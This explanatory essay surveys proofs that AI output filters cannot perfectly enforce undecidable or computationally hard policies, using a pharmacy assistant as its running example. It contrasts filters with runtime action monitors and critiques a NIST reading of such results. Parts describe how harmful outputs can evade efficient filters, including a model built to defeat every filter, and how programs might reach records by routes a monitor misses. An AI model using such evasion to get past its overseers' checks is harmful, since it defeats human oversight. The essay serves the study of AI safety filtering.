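A better checker would make fewer mistakes on the pharmacy's rules, but for some policies a proof shows that no checker could avoid mistakes entirely. The proof assumes that the policy classifies every possible response as allowed or forbidden. Vagueness is a different obstacle, because it leaves the policy undefined.

### Questions that no program can settle

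A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm, a fixed procedure that a computer could follow, always finishes and gives the right answer. For example, "Does this text contain the word 'overdose'?" is decidable because a program can search the whole text and report whether the word appears.

The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call this the halting problem, and it goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s.

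Suppose a program called Tester could always predict correctly whether another program will stop when given its own text as input. A programmer could then write Contrary, which reads a program's text, runs Tester on it, and runs forever if Tester predicts that the program will stop, but stops if Tester predicts that it will run forever. If Contrary is given its own text, whatever Tester predicts about it is wrong, so Tester can't exist.

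Many individual programs obviously stop, and many obviously don't. What can't exist is a single method that is right about all of them.

### When a perfect filter can exist

In November 2026, Amer and colleagues proved that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when the policy is decidable. They treat a policy as the set of all forbidden texts, and a filter as a program that reads a request and a response, always finishes, and either blocks or releases the response. A perfect filter blocks every forbidden response and releases every permitted one.

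For the easy half of the proof, if an algorithm can decide whether a text is forbidden, the filter can run that algorithm and block any text it identifies as forbidden.

For the other half, suppose that the pharmacy already has a perfect filter. Amer and colleagues turn it into an algorithm that decides the policy. Given any text, the algorithm does the following:

1. It looks for a request that could lead the model to write this text, because the filter needs to read a request too. It goes through every combination of a request and a set of random choices by the model, in a fixed order, and runs the model on each. Since the model can produce any text, the search eventually succeeds.
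2. It gives the filter that request together with the text.
3. It reports "forbidden" if the filter blocks the text and "permitted" if the filter releases it.

The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but it always ends, and decidability requires only that. The answer is correct because the text is a possible response to that request and the filter is perfect. A perfect filter would therefore make the policy decidable, so an undecidable policy can't have a perfect filter. A language model used as a checker is a program, so the same limit applies to it.

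Suppose the policy is undecidable and the pharmacy uses a cautious filter that never releases anything forbidden. All its mistakes are false alarms. If there were finitely many, they would fit on a list. An algorithm could then run the same search and call a text permitted if the filter released it or if it was on the list. That would decide the policy, which is impossible, so the filter must raise infinitely many false alarms.

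By the same reasoning, a filter that releases every permitted text also releases infinitely many forbidden ones. Every filter for such a policy is wrong about infinitely many texts, so an operator who corrects its mistakes one at a time will never finish.

Amer and colleagues prove that even a filter that makes random choices has at least a 50% chance of being wrong on some response. They also prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can examine the code of any given filter and always determine whether it blocks all of them. Such a proof is still possible for particular filters, such as one that blocks everything.

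### Banned phrases and harmful programs

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy. If the pharmacy forbids any response containing "halve your tablet" or "double your dose", a program can read the response once, track how much of either phrase it has just matched, and block the response if it finds a complete match. This takes one step per character and is always correct. The policy can also include a little context, for example by forbidding "overdose" unless the next word is "helpline".

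That filter is perfect, but the policy is poor, because it permits "take half of one instead".

For an undecidable policy, suppose that the assistant also writes small programs for the pharmacy's staff, under the rule "never output a program that would delete the customer records when run". Nothing about this rule is vague. But take any program P and consider a new program with two instructions:

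- Simulate P running on its own text, without carrying out any of P's actions.
- If the simulation ever stops, delete the customer records.

The new program deletes the records if and only if P stops. A perfect filter would have to block the new program if P stops and release it if P runs forever. That would solve the halting problem for every P, which is impossible, so no perfect filter can exist.

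Even a short program can be hard to judge. One might try the whole numbers in turn, looking for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and delete the records if it finds one. To determine whether the program would ever delete the records, the filter would have to settle the conjecture.

The filter could instead test each program on a copy of the records. The test will eventually expose a harmful program, but it may run forever on a safe one without confirming that it is safe. Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can even list all the safe programs. Training the model instead of filtering its output has the same problem, because any model that writes only safe programs must be unable to write infinitely many of the safe ones.

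A slightly different rule can be decidable. If it forbids only programs that delete the records within their first million steps, the filter can run each program for a million steps and check. The original rule also becomes decidable if the model writes only programs for which the filter can calculate an upper limit on the number of steps from their text.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made the undecidability argument earlier, in *LLM Censorship* (2023), by applying Rice's theorem to responses that contain programs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general algorithm can answer a question about what programs compute, unless the answer is the same for every program. They concluded that no filter can reliably detect programs with forbidden behaviour. Amer and colleagues credit them with one direction of the new theorem for this class of policies. They extend the argument to any policy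 and add the result about infinitely many false alarms. They also judge programs by the actions they take instead of the results they return, since a program can delete the records and never return a result.

### Watching what a program does

The pharmacy can protect its records without predicting what a program will do. It can run the program under a monitor that checks each action just before it happens and stops the program if that action would delete customer records.

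Amer and colleagues prove that this monitor prevents every deletion and stops a program only when it is about to delete something. The monitor only has to detect one action when it comes up, whereas a filter would have to work out everything the program might do.

The guarantee holds only if the pharmacy can specify the harmful actions exactly and the monitor detects every action in time to stop it. If a program can reach the records by a route the monitor doesn't cover, the proof no longer applies. The computer scientist Fred Schneider also established in 2000 that stopping a program can enforce only some kinds of rules. For example, a monitor of this kind can enforce "never delete the records" but not "make a backup sooner or later", because stopping the program would only prevent the backup.

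Monitoring doesn't solve the problem of the dose answer either. The harm there comes from what the dizzy man reads, so the monitor would have to block delivery of the text, and to do that it must evaluate the text just as a filter does. Amer and colleagues prove that no monitor can perfectly enforce an undecidable policy on texts at delivery. The same problem arises when a program only does something ordinary, such as writing a file, and the harm lies in what it writes. A monitor could in principle stop the harmful action that follows instead, but the pharmacy can't stop a man from halving a tablet at home.

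If the assistant had access to the prescription system, the monitor could stop it from changing his prescription, whatever the assistant had written to justify the change. Amer and colleagues therefore favour controlling an AI agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them.

Provably, no algorithm can identify every message that would lead an idealised reader to do harm. This reader carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. The result isn't a theorem about persuasion, since real people don't follow instructions that way.

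### When responses have a maximum length

The theorem about perfect filters doesn't apply to real services, because they cut responses off at some length and so their models can't produce every finite text. With a length limit, there are only finitely many possible responses, so some finite table gives the right verdict for each one. A program that looks up responses in that table is a perfect filter.

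This is true even of the policy on deleting records. The table has an entry for the program that searches for a counterexample, and that entry is either "forbidden" or "permitted", though perhaps nobody knows which.

A perfect filter can therefore exist without anybody being able to build it. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens can write 100,000^1,000 different responses of 1,000 tokens, a number with 5,001 digits. No computer could store the table of verdicts. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts, and the theorem doesn't rule that out for any particular length. But Amer and colleagues prove that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can produce a correct filter for every maximum length it might be given. Such an algorithm would decide the policy, because anybody could measure a text, produce the filter for that length and run it on the text.

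Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their use of Rice's theorem doesn't technically apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models have limited outputs. They offered another argument for responses of limited length. A text may be harmless to most readers but convey forbidden content to one who knows how to interpret it. If a filter can't determine what its reader can recover from a text, they argue, it would have to block everything or nothing. The table is still possible, because it enforces a fixed set of forbidden texts, whereas in this argument the same text can be forbidden for one reader and permitted for another. They also assume that the model follows complicated instructions without error, which they concede may not be true of existing models.

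### When checking would take too long

A filter is useful to a customer only if it reaches a verdict in a reasonable time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (July 2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, there are cases where a slow computation can identify harmful responses but no efficient filter can.

They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a preset, much longer time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have proposed several candidates, the best known of which dates from 1996.

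In Ball and colleagues' setting, the filter reads both the request and the response. It can use more computing time than the model did, but it has to be efficient, so its running time can't grow exponentially as the problem gets larger. A separate measure determines how harmful each response is. Neither the model nor the filter has access to this measure, and computing it may take far longer than the filter has. Ball and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a response's eventual effect on the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client.

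They prove that for any ordinary model whose responses vary enough, there is a second model, about as fast, whose responses are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can tell these responses apart from the ordinary model's harmless ones, so such a filter could block the harmful responses only by blocking the harmless ones about as often. Amer and colleagues cite this as a case where efficient filters may not exist even though exact ones do.

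Ball and colleagues prove that some model defeats every efficient filter, using a model they designed for the purpose. They concede that such models may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses have often become real ones in cryptography. They mention a flaw once seen as theoretical that thieves used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. An outside regulator who can't inspect a model also needs a filter that works on whatever model a company supplies, so a single counterexample rules out a general guarantee, though it doesn't show that filters fail on the model the pharmacy actually uses.

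Ball and colleagues also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. A pharmacist can see at once that the dose answer recommends a dose, so the theorem gives little reason to expect trouble there. The theorem is more relevant to long plans and complicated programs, whose effects may be hard for anyone to foresee.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the 2026 conference version of the work, concludes that an output filter can't reliably prevent harm if it has less computing power than whoever uses the response. It also concludes that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. The theorem about output filters doesn't support the second conclusion very well. It covers filters that use more computing time than the model, so matching the model's budget wouldn't avoid the problem.

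### Applying the theorems to a real service

A filter can be wrong about infinitely many texts and still hardly ever be wrong in use. For any model, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of what it will write. A filter that judges each of those texts correctly and blocks everything else never releases a forbidden response, and it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of responses. Amer and colleagues use this argument to show that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate, for any policy. As with the table, the argument doesn't show how to build the filter, and for an undecidable policy no single method could build one for every such collection.

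Computer security has a similar result. Fred Cohen showed in a 1987 paper that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, but people still use antivirus software because it catches many of the viruses they encounter.

A low average error rate doesn't protect against somebody who deliberately looks for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the average loss each time somebody uses the model:

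average loss ≥ share of uses by attackers × attackers' success rate × smallest loss from a success

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in 100 succeeds and each success does at least £1 million of damage, the average loss is at least £1 per use, even if the filter is right about everyone else. The pharmacy would have to estimate these numbers because they can't be derived mathematically. The limit also holds for decidable policies, so proving that a perfect filter could exist doesn't make an imperfect one safe.

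Theorems of this kind are easy to overinterpret. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement of arithmetic. Vassilev concludes that, for any policy, some hostile requests will evade it. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* (June 2026) presents this to the public as proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust".

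The proof doesn't establish that conclusion. Vassilev shows that it is impossible to prove that every algorithm that outputs a certain request is longer than a certain length. But a filter can block a request without proving anything about the algorithms that could output it. A filter that blocks every request also lets no hostile one through. The conclusion could therefore hold only for filters that must also release harmless requests, and the proof never uses that condition. Vassilev extends the claim to requests of limited length, but for those a finite table could again give every correct verdict.

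The conclusion may still be true of today's systems, because testers keep finding weaknesses in them. NIST recommends constantly searching for new weaknesses, updating the guardrails and planning to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but the record of successful attacks supports it better than the theorem does.

Amer and colleagues are more careful about their own theorem, and the best objection to applying it to a real service is that the service may not meet their conditions. Someone would have to show that the model can produce the texts the proof relies on, and that no algorithm can decide the policy. A service with a maximum response length fails the first condition. The pharmacy's rule on medical advice hasn't met the second, because it isn't about the behaviour of programs and nobody has shown that it is undecidable. The pharmacy could even make the rule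 decidable by defining a violation as whatever its current checker flags. The checker would then be perfect by that definition, but customers would still get the same wrong refusals.

So the pharmacy can learn very little from the theorem about how well its filter will work. The theorem does rule out a supplier's promise to enforce every policy perfectly on responses of any length. This is why Amer and colleagues prefer a stated error rate to a promise of perfection. They also want operators to separate what they have proved from what they have measured, and to name somebody with the time and authority to correct mistakes.

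The pharmacy could promise that its assistant will never change a prescription if a monitor controls every route into the prescription system. For medical advice, the pharmacy could report how many dose recommendations the filter missed and how many harmless answers it blocked in its latest tests, and name the pharmacist who reviews the errors.
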